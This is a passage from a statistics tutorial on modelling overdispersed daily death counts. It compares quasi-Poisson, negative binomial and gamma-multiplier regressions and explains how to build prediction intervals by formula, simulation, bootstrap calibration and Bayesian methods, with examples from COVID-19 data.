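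Conversely, a very flexible trend can make the estimate of φ too small for forecasting. It can follow every run of high or low days in the fitted data, which leaves only day-to-day variation in the residuals, but it cannot follow runs that have not happened yet.

### When the variance is below the mean

Independent deaths can hardly produce a φ much below 1, so a low estimate needs an explanation, and the first to consider is chance. With 5 residual degrees of freedom, true Poisson counts give an estimate below 1 more than half the time, but with 60 they give an estimate below 0.7 only about 4% of the time. Another common cause is smoothing the series before fitting.

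A third possibility is that the data were altered. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 COVID-19 deaths. These counts have a mean of 794.7 and a variance of 10.6, while Poisson counts would have a variance of about 795. Kobak simulated a million weeks of Poisson counts with this mean, and only 7 had a variance that low. The US counts for the same week had a mean of 1,656.9 and a variance of about 135,470, though much of that variance comes from the weekday pattern.

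Kobak then applied the test to 100 weeks of data from 237 countries and territories, and flagged those with at least 15 significant weeks in total or four in a row. He flagged 17 for their death counts and three more for their case counts. The test flagged 82 of 85 regions in Russia and none of the 60 reporting jurisdictions in the US. Nicaragua had reported exactly one death a week since the start of 2021.

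Eight of the ten countries where excess deaths most exceeded reported COVID-19 deaths were also on the list. Kobak considers deliberate tampering the most likely explanation, but does not treat the test as proof. A country can reach its daily limit for confirming cases, and an official can spread deaths evenly over several days without meaning to hide any. The test also misses many problems, because a country can undercount deaths badly and still report overdispersed numbers.

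When φ̂ is below 1, the safe choice for forecasting is to set φ to 1 and look into the data. Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data*, keep φ at 1 or above in their quasi-Poisson interval.

### Quasi-Poisson regression

The simplest fix keeps Poisson regression and changes only the assumed variance, from λ to φλ. This is no longer a complete probability model, because it does not give the probability of any particular count. Wedderburn (1974), in *Quasi-likelihood functions, generalized linear models, and the Gauss-Newton method*, showed that a relation between the mean and the variance is enough to define a quasi-likelihood, which can replace the likelihood when estimating the coefficients.

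For the log link, the quasi-likelihood equations are

Σₜ (yₜ − λₜ) xₜ / φ = 0

and since φ is the same for every day, it cancels. The coefficients and fitted counts are therefore exactly those of the Poisson regression. McCullagh (1983), in *Quasi-Likelihood Functions*, showed that such estimates are optimal in a certain sense for long series, given only correct assumptions about means and variances.

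The standard errors do change. In general, the covariance matrix of the coefficients is approximately

A⁻¹ B A⁻¹, where A = Σₜ λₜ xₜᵀxₜ and B = Σₜ Var(Yₜ) xₜᵀxₜ

If the variance is λ, then B = A and the matrix is A⁻¹, which is what Poisson software reports. If the variance is φλ, then B = φA and the matrix is φA⁻¹, so every standard error is √φ times as large. With 14 days of data and an expected count of 1,500, the standard error of the daily growth rate is 0.17 percentage points under Poisson and 1.4 with φ = 65.

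The procedure is to fit the Poisson regression, calculate φ̂ from its residuals, and multiply the standard errors by √φ̂. In R, the glm function does all of this when the family is set to quasipoisson, according to the topmodels documentation.

The quasi-Poisson model has no likelihood, so it has no ordinary AIC and no distribution from which to simulate future days. A forecaster who wants simulations can use a distribution with the right mean and variance, such as a negative binomial whose squared-term coefficient κ is (φ − 1)/λ, recalculated for each day.

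### Negative binomial regression

The negative binomial model returns to the fluctuating rate and gives it a specific form. The rate on a given day is λ times a random factor that follows a gamma distribution, a distribution on the positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance κ. The variance of the rate is then κλ², and the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = λ + κλ²

Averaging the Poisson probabilities over the gamma distribution gives an exact formula for every count:

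P(Y = k) = [Γ(k + 1/κ) / (k! Γ(1/κ))] · (κλ / (1 + κλ))^k · (1 + κλ)^(−1/κ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. As κ approaches 0 this becomes the Poisson distribution. The formula is useful for judging odd days. With κ = 0.059, about the size of the US estimate below, and 50 expected deaths, the probability of a zero is less than one in ten billion. Even this much overdispersion does not make the zero of March 20 believable, so it was almost certainly a reporting error.

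Software finds β and κ by maximum likelihood, usually in turns. For the current κ it solves

Σₜ (yₜ − λₜ) xₜ / (1 + κλₜ) = 0

then finds the best κ for those fitted counts, and repeats until neither changes. Many programs report 1/κ, sometimes under the name "dispersion parameter" or "size", so a larger number can mean less dispersion.

Dividing by 1 + κλ changes the coefficients because it changes each day's weight in the fit. Ver Hoef and Boveng (2007) compare the weights in *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression*. In quasi-Poisson regression, a day's weight is proportional to its expected count λ. In negative binomial regression, the weight is λ/(1 + κλ), which levels off at 1/κ as λ grows. With κ = 0.059, days with expected counts of 200 and 1,500 have nearly equal weights, about 16 and 17. In quasi-Poisson regression, the larger day has 7.5 times the weight of the smaller one.

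For an epidemic curve, the small, unreliable counts of early March therefore influence the trend far more than they do in quasi-Poisson regression. A day with 5 expected deaths has nearly a quarter of the weight of a day with 1,500, compared with one three-hundredth in quasi-Poisson regression. The zero on March 20, which has little effect on a Poisson regression, becomes an influential outlier. The fitted counts also no longer add up to the observed total.

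For overdispersed data, negative binomial confidence intervals should be wider than Poisson intervals. Mirmomeni and colleagues, who recommend the negative binomial for COVID-19 deaths, write that its intervals would probably be narrower.

### The gamma-multiplier model

Kim and colleagues also use a gamma factor with mean 1, but they apply it to the count instead of the rate. In their model, Y* is a Poisson count with mean λ, and the reported number is the whole-number part of ZY*, where Z is the gamma factor, independent of Y*, with variance 1/ξ. They describe Z as a random contamination of the observed number of deaths. The idea comes from survival analysis, where an unobserved "frailty" raises or lowers a person's risk.

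Ignoring the rounding, the mean is E[Z]E[Y*] = λ. For the variance, E[Z²] = 1 + 1/ξ and E[Y*²] = λ + λ², so

Var(Y) = (1 + 1/ξ)(λ + λ²) − λ² = λ(1 + 1/ξ) + λ²/ξ

The negative binomial variance with κ = 1/ξ is λ + λ²/ξ. The variance of the model with Z is larger by λ/ξ, because Z also magnifies the Poisson scatter in Y*. The ratio of the two variances is at most 1 + 1/ξ, and it is almost exactly 1 at large counts. Rounding down lowers the mean by about half a death, which matters only for very small counts.

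The fitting method is where the two models really differ. Kim and colleagues estimate the coefficients with the ordinary Poisson equations, so their fitted counts are the same as those of a quasi-Poisson regression. They then choose ξ so that the squared deviations add up to the total variance in the model. They solve this equation by repeated corrections, but it is linear in 1/ξ and has a direct solution:

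ξ̂ = Σₜ λ̂ₜ(1 + λ̂ₜ) / Σₜ [(yₜ − λ̂ₜ)² − λ̂ₜ]

For the invented week, the numerator is 6,286,600 and the denominator is 20,400 − 6,600 = 13,800, so ξ̂ = 456. At an expected count of 1,000, the variance is then about 3,200, compared with 4,170 under quasi-Poisson. Most of the gap arises because the equation for ξ doesn't adjust for the two estimated coefficients, whereas dividing by n − k does so for φ̂. With 12 coefficients and 76 days, the shortfall is smaller but still about a sixth of the variance.

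The standard errors come from the matrix A⁻¹BA⁻¹, with B calculated using the new variance. Multiplying the Poisson standard errors by a single factor such as √φ would not give the same result, because the variance is no longer a fixed multiple of the expected count.

For the US series through May 15, with a fifth-degree trend and weekday terms, ξ̂ was 16.89, so the multiplier has a standard deviation of 1/√16.89, or 24%. As in Ethiopia, how much of this variation is real depends on the trend. With a straight-line trend and no weekday terms, ξ̂ was only 2.66, which gives a standard deviation of 61%. Switching to the fifth-degree trend reduced it to 32%, and adding the weekday terms reduced it to 24%.

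April 16 probably accounts for a large part of what remains. The formula for ξ̂ sums squared deviations without dividing them by the fitted count, so it is even more sensitive than φ̂ to a large deviation at the peak. If the fitted count for April 16 was about 2,400, its squared deviation was 6.4 million, probably more than half of the sum for all 76 days. If that is right, removing the day would at least double ξ̂ and reduce the scatter to 17% or less.

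### Why the choice matters when deaths rise or fall

At an expected count of 1,500, ξ = 16.89 gives a variance of about 134,800 and a standard deviation of 367, against 39 under Poisson. A quasi-Poisson model has the same variance there if φ is about 90. Away from 1,500 the two models part company:

| Expected count | SD, Poisson | SD, quasi-Poisson (φ = 90) | SD, gamma-multiplier (ξ = 16.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
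| 20 | 4 | 42 | 7 |
| 200 | 14 | 134 | 51 |
| 1,500 | 39 | 367 | 367 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 474 | 610 |

The standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the expected count in the quasi-Poisson model and nearly proportional to the expected count itself in the gamma-multiplier model. The negative binomial with κ = 1/16.89 gives almost the same figures as the gamma-multiplier model.

A forecaster fits the variance formula to past counts and applies it to the counts expected next. If deaths stay near their recent level, either formula will do. If deaths have been around 1,500 a day and are falling towards 200, quasi-Poisson intervals are more than twice as wide as gamma-multiplier intervals, and their lower limits fall below zero. If deaths are rising towards 2,500, the quasi-Poisson intervals are about a fifth narrower, which is the more dangerous error for a hospital.

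The earlier estimate of φ = 65 is consistent with ξ = 16.89, since the two models have equal variance at an expected count of about 1,080, close to the average of 1,130 for the whole series. But the forecasts from May 15 were for days with fewer deaths. At an expected count of 650, the standard deviation is 206 with φ = 65 and 160 with ξ = 16.89.

The quasi-Poisson and gamma-multiplier models also give different results for the 0 deaths recorded on March 20 and the 110 recorded the next day. With 50 expected deaths, a quasi-Poisson model with φ = 90 has a standard deviation of 67, so neither count would be unusual. The gamma-multiplier model has a standard deviation of 14, so 0 is 3.5 standard deviations too low and 110 is more than 4 too high. These counts are probably a reporting error, so the gamma-multiplier model's result is more sensible here.

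### What happens when the Poisson variance is wrong

*Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) measures this overconfidence in a problem related to forecasting deaths. The effective reproductive number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. EpiEstim, a widely used R package, estimates it from case counts over a short window, assuming that each day's count is Poisson. This amounts to a Poisson regression with recent cases as the only covariate.

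A Poisson standard error is too small by a factor of √φ, so the true coverage of a confidence interval with nominal level 1 − α is

1 − 2Φ(−z/√φ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is the usual multiplier, such as 1.645 for 90%. They tested the formula on simulated epidemics with a constant R, 1,000 for each of four settings. With R = 1.5 and a variance 1.5 times the mean, nominal 90% Poisson intervals contained the true R in 82% of cases. With a variance six times the mean, they did so in only 50%. The formula gives the same two figures. For φ = 65, it gives a 95% interval a coverage of 19%.

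Quasi-Poisson and negative binomial regressions had coverage close to the nominal level, with slight shortfalls for short windows and high dispersion. Němcová and colleagues also found that assuming a different variance formula from the one that generated the data made little difference. This is reassuring for confidence intervals, which depend on the variance summed over all the days in the window. It is less reassuring for prediction intervals, because a forecast for one day needs the right variance at that day's expected count.

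They also reanalysed three outbreaks: influenza among US military personnel, COVID-19 in Austria and Ebola in Guinea. For influenza and COVID-19, the Poisson intervals were too narrow to distinguish from the estimate on a graph. For Ebola, the Poisson intervals rarely included R = 1, the threshold between a growing and a shrinking epidemic, while the quasi-Poisson intervals often did. Someone using the Poisson intervals would have been confident that the epidemic was growing or shrinking when the data left this uncertain.

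### Choosing a variance formula

Choosing between a quasi-Poisson and a negative binomial model changed Ver Hoef and Boveng's estimate of harbor seal numbers by a factor of two. They used aerial counts from 423 sites in southern Southeast Alaska, made between August 18 and 27, 1998. They modelled the counts by site, date, time of day and tide, and estimated how many seals would have been visible under the best conditions. The quasi-Poisson estimate was 38,884 seals and the negative binomial estimate was 80,609.

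The two regressions gave different date effects because they weighted the sites differently. Sites with 10 to 32 seals had almost as much weight in the negative binomial regression as sites with 32 to 100, and the small sites had a very steep date effect. A separate fit to the 197 small sites estimated 84,343 seals on August 18 and 5,091 on August 21, a drop that is inconsistent with what biologists know about seals. A negative binomial regression on only the 226 large sites gave nearly the same date effect as the quasi-Poisson regression on all sites. They preferred quasi-Poisson here because they wanted to estimate a total, and large sites make up most of it. They conclude that there is "no general answer", and report that the two methods usually agreed on data from other regions.

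AIC cannot be used to choose between quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models, because a quasi-Poisson model has no likelihood. Ver Hoef and Boveng suggest grouping the fitted counts into bins and plotting the average squared residual in each bin against the average fitted count. If the points lie on a straight line through the origin, the variance is proportional to the mean. If they curve upward, a variance with a squared term fits better. In the seal data, the negative binomial model fitted slightly better at small expected counts, and the quasi-Poisson model fitted much better at large ones.

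This check works well for daily deaths in an epidemic, because the expected counts range from a handful to thousands. With ten days in a bin, each average has a relative error of about 45%, but at an expected count of 200 the two formulas in the table above give variances that differ by a factor of seven. April 16 has to be excluded first, because in a bin of ten days near the peak it would add about 640,000 to an average that should be around 340,000. The plot helps little when the expected count hardly changes. As Menssen and colleagues point out, if all the expected counts are equal, the two formulas describe the same variance, and the choice between them does not matter until the forecast moves away from that level.

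The likely cause of the variation can also help in choosing a model. Němcová and colleagues link the linear form to differences in how many people each infected person infects, and the squared form to a transmission rate that changes over time. In national deaths by date of report, much of the scatter comes from offices that file late or catch up. These delays shift a share of the day's deaths, so their effect grows with the number of deaths, which is a reason to use a squared term. Kim and colleagues use Poisson equations for the trend and a squared term for the variance, which also avoids giving too much weight to the doubtful counts of early March.

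A large difference between quasi-Poisson and negative binomial coefficients can mean that both models are missing something. In the influenza data, Němcová and colleagues found clear differences between the two and traced them to a weekday pattern that neither model included.

Negative binomial fits can also fail to converge. In one simulation study this happened in 18.7% of runs, nearly all of them in settings with little overdispersion. In those settings the best-fitting κ is close to zero and the likelihood is almost flat across very small values of κ, so the search has no clear place to stop. The study used the Poisson model for the failed runs, which is reasonable because the two models are then nearly the same. A national series with φ in the tens should not have this problem, but a county with two or three deaths a day may. For such a county, quasi-Poisson regression with φ no lower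 than 1 is the easier choice.

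## The interval for a single future day

A forecast of one day's deaths has two sources of error. The actual number of deaths varies randomly around its expected value, and the regression estimates that expected value with some error. A prediction interval must account for the variance of both.

### Adding the two variances

Let λ be the true expected count on the future day, λ̂ the estimate from the regression, and Y the number of deaths that occur. The forecast error is

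Y − λ̂ = (Y − λ) + (λ − λ̂)

If the days are independent, the scatter on the future day has no connection with the past counts behind λ̂, so the variances add:

Var(Y − λ̂) = Var(Y) + Var(λ̂)

Var(Y) is φλ in the quasi-Poisson model and λ + κλ² in the negative binomial model. Var(λ̂) is easiest to work out on the log scale, where the estimate is x₀β̂, the future day's row of known numbers times the estimated coefficients. Its variance is

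s² = x₀ C x₀ᵀ

where C is the covariance matrix of the coefficients. R's predict function returns s, the standard error of the log mean, if the user asks for standard errors. A small error δ in the logarithm changes the expected count by about λδ, so Var(λ̂) is about λ̂²s². The prediction intervals are

quasi-Poisson: λ̂ ± z √(φ̂λ̂ + λ̂²s²)

variance with a squared term: λ̂ ± z √(λ̂ + κ̂λ̂² + λ̂²s²)

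where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the gamma-multiplier model, Kim and colleagues use λ̂(1 + λ̂)/ξ̂ in place of κ̂λ̂². The same team later surveyed other ways to build such intervals, with and without covariates (Kim, Lieberman and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction intervals for Poisson-based regression models*).

The matrix C must also account for overdispersion. If a forecaster takes s from a plain Poisson fit and includes φ̂ only in the first term, the second term will be too small by a factor of φ.

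### A worked example

Suppose the expected count for a day next week is 1,000, κ is 0.059, as in the US series, and s is 0.05. The variance has three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson scatter | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Extra variance, 0.059 × 1,000² | 59,000 | 94.4% |
| Error in the expected count, 1,000² × 0.05² | 2,500 | 4.0% |

For a forecast of 1,000 deaths, the total variance is 62,500, so the standard deviation is 250 and the 95% prediction interval runs from 510 to 1,490. A plain Poisson interval would run from 938 to 1,062, about an eighth as wide.

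The error in the expected count hardly affects this interval, which would run from 520 to 1,480 without it. The error would contribute as much as the extra variance only if s reached √0.059, or 0.24, which can easily happen. For example, a straight-line trend fitted to 14 days of US-like data has an s of about 0.33 when extrapolated 17 days ahead.

With a squared term, the distance from the forecast to either limit, as a share of the expected count, is

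1.96 √(1/λ̂ + κ̂ + s²)

which is 49% in the example. More data reduces s and more deaths reduce 1/λ̂, but the share cannot fall below 1.96√κ, or 48%. The quasi-Poisson share has φ̂/λ̂ in place of the first two terms, so it does shrink as deaths rise. With φ = 60 it is also about 48% at 1,000 deaths a day, but only 15% at 10,000, leaving s out in both cases.

The formulas treat φ̂ or κ̂ as exact, which makes little difference if the series is long. Student's t distribution allows for an estimated variance, and with 76 days and 12 coefficients it gives 2.00 in place of 1.96. With 14 days, a straight line and weekday terms, only 6 residual degrees of freedom remain, and the t value is 2.45. An interval that used 1.96 would then cover only about 90% of outcomes, even if the deviations were normal and the trend was right.

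### The shape of the distribution

The limits 510 and 1,490 are equally far from 1,000 because the normal curve is symmetric, but overdispersed counts usually have a longer tail above the mean than below it. The table shows 95% ranges, with 2.5% in each tail, for three distributions with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 250.

| Distribution | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 510 | 1,490 |
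| Negative binomial | 571 | 1,546 |
| Lognormal | 599 | 1,572 |

If the counts follow the negative binomial distribution, the normal interval still contains about 95% of them, but about 1% fall below it and 3.7% above it, instead of 2.5% on each side. A hospital that planned for up to 1,490 deaths would therefore see more than that about 1.5 times as often as it expected.

A quasi-Poisson model with φ = 60 has the same variance at 1,000 deaths, so it gives the same normal interval. The model specifies only a mean and a variance, and all three distributions in the table match both, so it can't be used to choose between them. A quasi-Poisson prediction interval therefore always requires an added assumption about the distribution's shape. A series of 76 days provides little evidence for checking that assumption, since only about two days should fall in each 2.5% tail.

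The normality assumption matters more when few deaths are expected. With an expected count of 100 and φ = 60, the normal interval runs from −52 to 252, before adding any estimation error. Raising the lower limit to zero still leaves the upper limit too low. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance gives an upper limit of about 300.

### Simulating the interval

Simulation gives a skewed interval without a formula for its limits. Haman (2017), in *Generalized Linear Models with ciTools*, describes the recipe in the R package ciTools:

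1. Fit the regression and keep the estimated coefficients and their covariance matrix.
2. Draw a new set of coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with that covariance matrix.
3. Calculate the future day's expected count from the new coefficients.
4. Draw one count from the assumed distribution with that expected count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the simulated counts as the limits.

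Step 2 accounts for the error in the expected count, and step 4 accounts for the scatter around it. For a quasi-Poisson fit, ciTools uses the negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance in step 4, so the added assumption about the distribution comes from the software instead of the forecaster.

When s is small, simulation gives nearly the same limits as a negative binomial distribution with the total variance. The two methods differ when s is large, because drawing coefficients on the log scale multiplies the expected count by a random factor instead of adding a random amount. When s is raised from 0.05 to 0.33 in the worked example, the normal formula gives 194 to 1,806, while simulation gives roughly 430 to 2,160. The simulated interval is more believable because the expected count could be 39% above 1,000 or 28% below it, which is not symmetric.

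Simulated limits change from run to run. ciTools' *Prediction Intervals for Negative Binomial Linear Models* gives a default of 2,000 simulations. The upper limit in the worked example would typically move by about 20 deaths between runs with 2,000 simulations, and by about 6 with 20,000, the number Haman uses in the ciTools examples. The extra simulations take little time because the model is fitted only once.

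ciTools does not simulate the uncertainty in φ̂. Haman reports that this has a negligible effect on coverage, which fits the t values above for long series but not for short ones. ciTools' *Prediction Intervals for Generalized Linear Models* also warns that the intervals for counts are only approximate.

Haman tested the method with 10,000 simulated data sets for each sample size. For Poisson data, coverage was about half a percentage point above the nominal 95%. For negative binomial data with κ = 0.25, coverage was too low in small samples and close to 95% in larger ones. The average width of the intervals grew slightly with the sample size, which Haman found concerning. The tests predicted a new count at the midpoint of the observed range, where the trend is most certain, whereas a forecast is for a day beyond the end of the range.

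Another R package, trending, calculates a prediction interval without simulation. It finds a confidence interval for the expected count, then takes the lower quantile of a count distribution whose mean is the lower confidence limit, and the upper quantile of one whose mean is the upper limit. In the worked example, the confidence interval runs from 907 to 1,103, and the prediction interval from about 525 to 1,692. This is too wide, and would contain about 98% of outcomes, because the method assumes that the error in the trend and the day's scatter both reach their limits in the same direction. In effect it adds the two standard deviations, 50 and 245, when it should add the variances.

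The package's documentation compares the two approaches on simulated data with φ = 5 and 100 observations. For an expected count of 9.5, ciTools gave a 90% interval of 2 to 20 and trending gave 2 to 22. With the uncertainty in the trend switched off, trending also gave 2 to 20. The gap is small because 100 observations give a precise estimate of the expected count. It grows with s, so it would be larger for a forecast several weeks ahead.

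### What a plug-in interval loses

A plug-in interval leaves out λ̂²s², the term for estimation error. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this omission in four sets of simulations, with 10,000 runs for each sample size. In the set with the most coefficients, the logarithm of the expected count was a fifth-degree polynomial in a covariate that ranged from 0 to 1, and expected counts were between about 18 and 33. The corrected interval in the table includes the estimation error.

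| Observations | Plug-in coverage | Corrected coverage | Mean width, plug-in | Mean width, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91.3% | 95.0% | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 93.0% | 95.0% | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 94.4% | 95.1% | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| 200 | 94.7% | 95.1% | 17.6 | 18.0 |

The ratio of coefficients to observations explains most of the plug-in column. In a Poisson or quasi-Poisson regression with k coefficients and n observations, the ratio of the estimation variance to the scatter variance averages exactly k/n over the observed points. With 6 coefficients and 30 observations, the average ratio is 0.2. At that ratio, the true standard deviation of the prediction error is √1.2 times the one the plug-in interval uses, so a nominal 95% interval should cover 92.6% of outcomes. The simulated figure is a little lower, probably because some new points landed near the edge of the data or just beyond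 it, where the fitted curve is less certain.

The rule also works without a trend. When Kim and colleagues estimated a single Poisson mean of 100 from five observations, k/n was again 0.2, and the plug-in interval covered 92.2%. For the US series, k/n is 12/76, or 0.16, which would put plug-in coverage at about 93% for a typical day inside the series. Coverage will be lower for a future day.

Kim and colleagues also tried an interval based on the square root of the count, which has a variance of about 1/4 whatever the mean. This interval did as well as the corrected interval at large counts but badly at small ones. With an expected count of 1, its coverage fell to 75%, and more data made it worse, so it is unsuitable for a county with one or two deaths a day.

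Kim and colleagues simulated only Poisson counts, so they did not test the interval for overdispersed counts that they later used for US deaths. They note that this interval contained most of the observed daily counts, but they had used the same counts to fit the trend and estimate ξ. The k/n rule suggests that plug-in coverage would be similar for quasi-Poisson data, since φ multiplies both variances, but it does not account for the effect of a poorly estimated ξ.

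### Widths beyond the observed range

In another simulation, the covariate came from a normal distribution and the log of the expected count was a cubic polynomial. The new point therefore sometimes fell outside the range of the fitted data. With 30 observations, the average width was 13.6 for the plug-in intervals and 2,011 for the corrected intervals.

The average width is a poor guide to the typical interval. The standard deviation of the corrected widths was 197,119, and a single interval about 20 million wide among 10,000 ordinary ones would give roughly this mean and standard deviation. In most runs, the new point was within the range of the data and the two intervals were probably similar.

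Coverage does not account for an interval's width. The corrected interval covered 94.7% of outcomes in this setting because an interval that runs from zero to several million contains the outcome. The plug-in interval covered 92.3% and could miss by a wide margin, as in the earlier example with a cubic trend.

Widths grow much more slowly with a straight-line trend on the log scale. For n days of data and a roughly constant expected count,

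s² = (φ/λ) [1/n + d²/S]

where d is the number of days from the middle of the data to the forecast day, and S is the sum of squared distances of the observed days from the middle. With 28 days of data, φ = 65 and 1,500 deaths a day, s is 0.08 one day ahead, 0.15 at 17 days and 0.36 at 60 days. The 95% intervals from the normal formula are 843 to 2,157, then 739 to 2,261, then 277 to 2,723, if the fitted trend is flat.

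A very wide interval is still useful because it shows that the fitted curve gives little information about deaths on that date. The forecaster should then use a simpler trend or a shorter horizon. Reporting the narrower plug-in interval would hide the problem.

### Calibration by bootstrap

A forecaster can account for estimation error without a formula by simulating the whole forecasting exercise many times, measuring how often the interval misses, and widening it until it misses as often as it should. Tian and colleagues trace this method, called calibration, to a 1990 paper by Beran. They explain that the coverage error of a plug-in interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, and that of a calibrated interval in proportion to 1/n². Doubling the data should therefore halve the first error and quarter the second.

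Beran's method changes the quantile used for the upper limit. The forecaster simulates a data set from the fitted model, refits the model to it, simulates a new count from the original fit, and records what share of the refitted distribution lies at or below that count. After repeating this many times, the forecaster takes the 97.5% quantile of the recorded shares and uses it in place of 97.5%. In the setting with 30 observations and 6 coefficients, this level would be about 98.4%.

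Menssen and colleagues change the multiplier instead, and do so separately for the two limits:

1. Fit the quasi-Poisson or negative binomial model to the data.
2. Simulate 10,000 data sets from the fitted model, each with the same layout as the real one.
3. Simulate one new count to go with each data set.
4. Refit the model to each simulated data set, and calculate its expected count and the standard error of its prediction.
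5. Search for the multiplier qₗ that puts the lower limit, the expected count minus qₗ standard errors, at or below the new count in 97.5% of the cases.
6. Search in the same way for the multiplier qᵤ that puts the upper limit at or above the new count in 97.5% of the cases.
7. Use qₗ and qᵤ in place of 1.96 in the interval for the real data.

Because the two multipliers can differ, the interval can be asymmetric. Menssen and colleagues applied the method to 66 control groups from the Ames test, in which laboratories count mutated bacterial colonies. The groups averaged 25 colonies, and φ̂ was 3.18. The uncalibrated quasi-Poisson interval ran from 7.4 to 42.7, and the calibrated one from 9.7 to 45.2. The calibrated multipliers were therefore about 1.71 for the lower limit and 2.23 for the upper. Calibration shifted the interval upward and left its width almost unchanged.

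They tested the method in 36 settings, which combined 5, 10, 20 or 100 past groups, an average of 5, 20 or 100 colonies per dish with three dishes per group, and φ of about 1, 3 or 5. In each setting, they simulated 5,000 sets of past groups with one new group for each. In the worst setting, control limits based on the Poisson distribution covered only 58% of the new groups. The formula for an overconfident interval also gives 58% for the hardest case, φ = 5 with five past groups. The true variance is then 5 × (1 + 1/5) = 6 times the Poisson variance, so the Poisson limits extend only 1.96/√6 ≈ 0.8 true standard deviations on each side, a range that contains 58% of a normal distribution.

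The uncalibrated quasi-Poisson and negative binomial intervals covered too few new groups when the data were overdispersed and there were fewer than 20 past groups. When counts were low, nearly all the misses were above the upper limit, because the lower limit was almost never too high. The calibrated intervals covered close to 95% of new groups even with five past groups, and about 2.5% fell beyond each limit. The calibrated intervals were slightly too wide when there were few groups and no overdispersion.

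In another set of simulations, of upper limits only, Menssen and colleagues fitted the quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models to data generated from each. Coverage was close to 95% even when the variance formula was wrong. The models differed mainly in how often the fit converged. With an expected count of 0.1 and ten or fewer patients, the negative binomial fit converged in fewer than half of the data sets, and in only 24.5% in one setting, while the quasi-Poisson fit always converged. The coverage figures exclude failed fits, so for very small counts they describe only the data sets where the negative binomial fit converged.

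### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval includes the uncertainty in the dispersion automatically. The forecaster updates a prior distribution for the mean and κ with the data, then draws a mean and a κ from the updated distribution before drawing each new count. Hasan, Murshed and Hasan (2026), in *Bayesian credible and prediction intervals for the two-parameter negative binomial (NB2) model*, tested this for samples of 20 to 200 counts with a constant mean. In the settings with a mean of 1 or 3, nominal 95% intervals contained the new count between 95.5% and 99.2% of the time. Some of the excess coverage is unavoidable with such small counts.

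Three families of priors gave almost the same intervals with 100 or more observations. With 20 observations and κ = 10, they gave average widths of 10.9, 12.8 and 16.6 for the same data, so the choice of prior matters when the data are scarce and very dispersed. Coverage for a single new count stayed between 96.5% and 99% when Hasan and colleagues generated the data from other distributions, including one with extra zeros.

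The comparison with maximum likelihood is less convincing. With a mean of 5, κ = 1 and 50 observations, an interval from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates from the fitted model, had only 68% coverage and an average width of 8.9. The Bayesian interval had an average width of 20.3, which is about right for a distribution with a standard deviation of 5.5. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 5 would give an interval from 1 to 10, about as wide as the bootstrap interval, and it would contain 70% of these overdispersed counts. The maximum likelihood fits probably estimated almost no overdispersion in many of the runs, which would point to a fault in the fitting and not in the bootstrap.

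The Bayesian and bootstrap methods gave almost the same intervals on real data. Hasan and colleagues used the number of days that each of 146 schoolchildren was absent, which had a mean of 16.5 and a variance of 264. Both methods gave an interval of 0 to 61 days for another child, while the normal approximation gave 0 to 49. For the number of seizures that each of 59 epilepsy patients had in eight weeks, the Bayesian interval was 3 to 91, the bootstrap interval 3 to 90 and the normal interval 0 to 77. In both cases, the normal approximation set the upper limit too low, as in the worked example.

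The default prior would need changing for national deaths because it puts 95% of its probability on a mean between 0.02 and 50. If s is 0.05, the prior would lower an estimate of 1,000 deaths by only about 4, but with two weeks of noisy data it could lower the estimate noticeably.

### From laboratory groups to a trending series

The main condition in Menssen and colleagues' work, which they call strong but necessary, is that past and future groups are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same process and their order carries no information. Schoolchildren in one sample meet this condition about as well as laboratory groups do, but daily deaths do not. Good coverage for exchangeable groups is therefore only weak evidence that the intervals will cover future daily deaths well.

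The first difficulty is that the estimation error can be large. With exchangeable groups of equal size, the estimation variance is 20% of the scatter variance for five groups and 5% for 20 groups. When a straight line fitted to US-like data is used to forecast 17 days ahead, the estimation variance is 54% of the scatter variance if the line is fitted to 28 days, and two and a half times the scatter variance if it is fitted to 14 days.

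The extra variance may also be different on the day of the forecast. The expected count is the same across laboratory groups but changes during an epidemic, so the choice of variance formula matters there. High counts in an epidemic also tend to follow high counts. The simulations in step 2 treat the groups as independent, so using them for daily deaths would make the calibrated interval too narrow when the last few days had all been above the trend.

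The most important difference is that the next laboratory group has the same mean as the earlier ones, while the next month of deaths may not follow the fitted curve at all. Bootstrap calibration cannot detect this, because it simulates data from the fitted curve and checks the interval against new counts from the same curve. It therefore corrects for errors in the coefficients but not for a wrong trend.

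Calibration can still help with a trending series, but the forecaster has to run the simulations. In the R package predint, by Menssen and colleagues, the functions quasi_pois_pi and neg_bin_pi produce calibrated intervals for groups without a trend. A separate function, bisection, only searches for the multipliers, using lists of the expected counts, standard errors and new counts from the simulations. To produce these lists from a regression, the forecaster can simulate whole series with the fitted trend and weekday effects, refit the regression to each one, and forecast the same future day each time. If the forecaster chose the degree of the trend from the data, they should repeat the choice for every simulated series. The multipliers will then also reflect the chance of picking the wrong degree, although only among the curves considered.

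## The interval for a cumulative total

The number of US deaths reported by June 1, 2020 would be the 85,906 reported by May 15 plus 17 daily counts that were still unknown. The expected total is 85,906 plus the sum of the expected daily counts, whether or not the days are correlated. *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, part of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, explains that prediction intervals can't be added this way because the forecast errors for different periods are correlated.

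### What goes wrong when daily limits are added

If the error of each daily forecast is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, each day's 95% interval extends 1.96σ on either side of the forecast. Adding the 17 lower limits and, separately, the 17 upper limits gives an interval for the total that extends 17 × 1.96σ = 33.3σ on either side.

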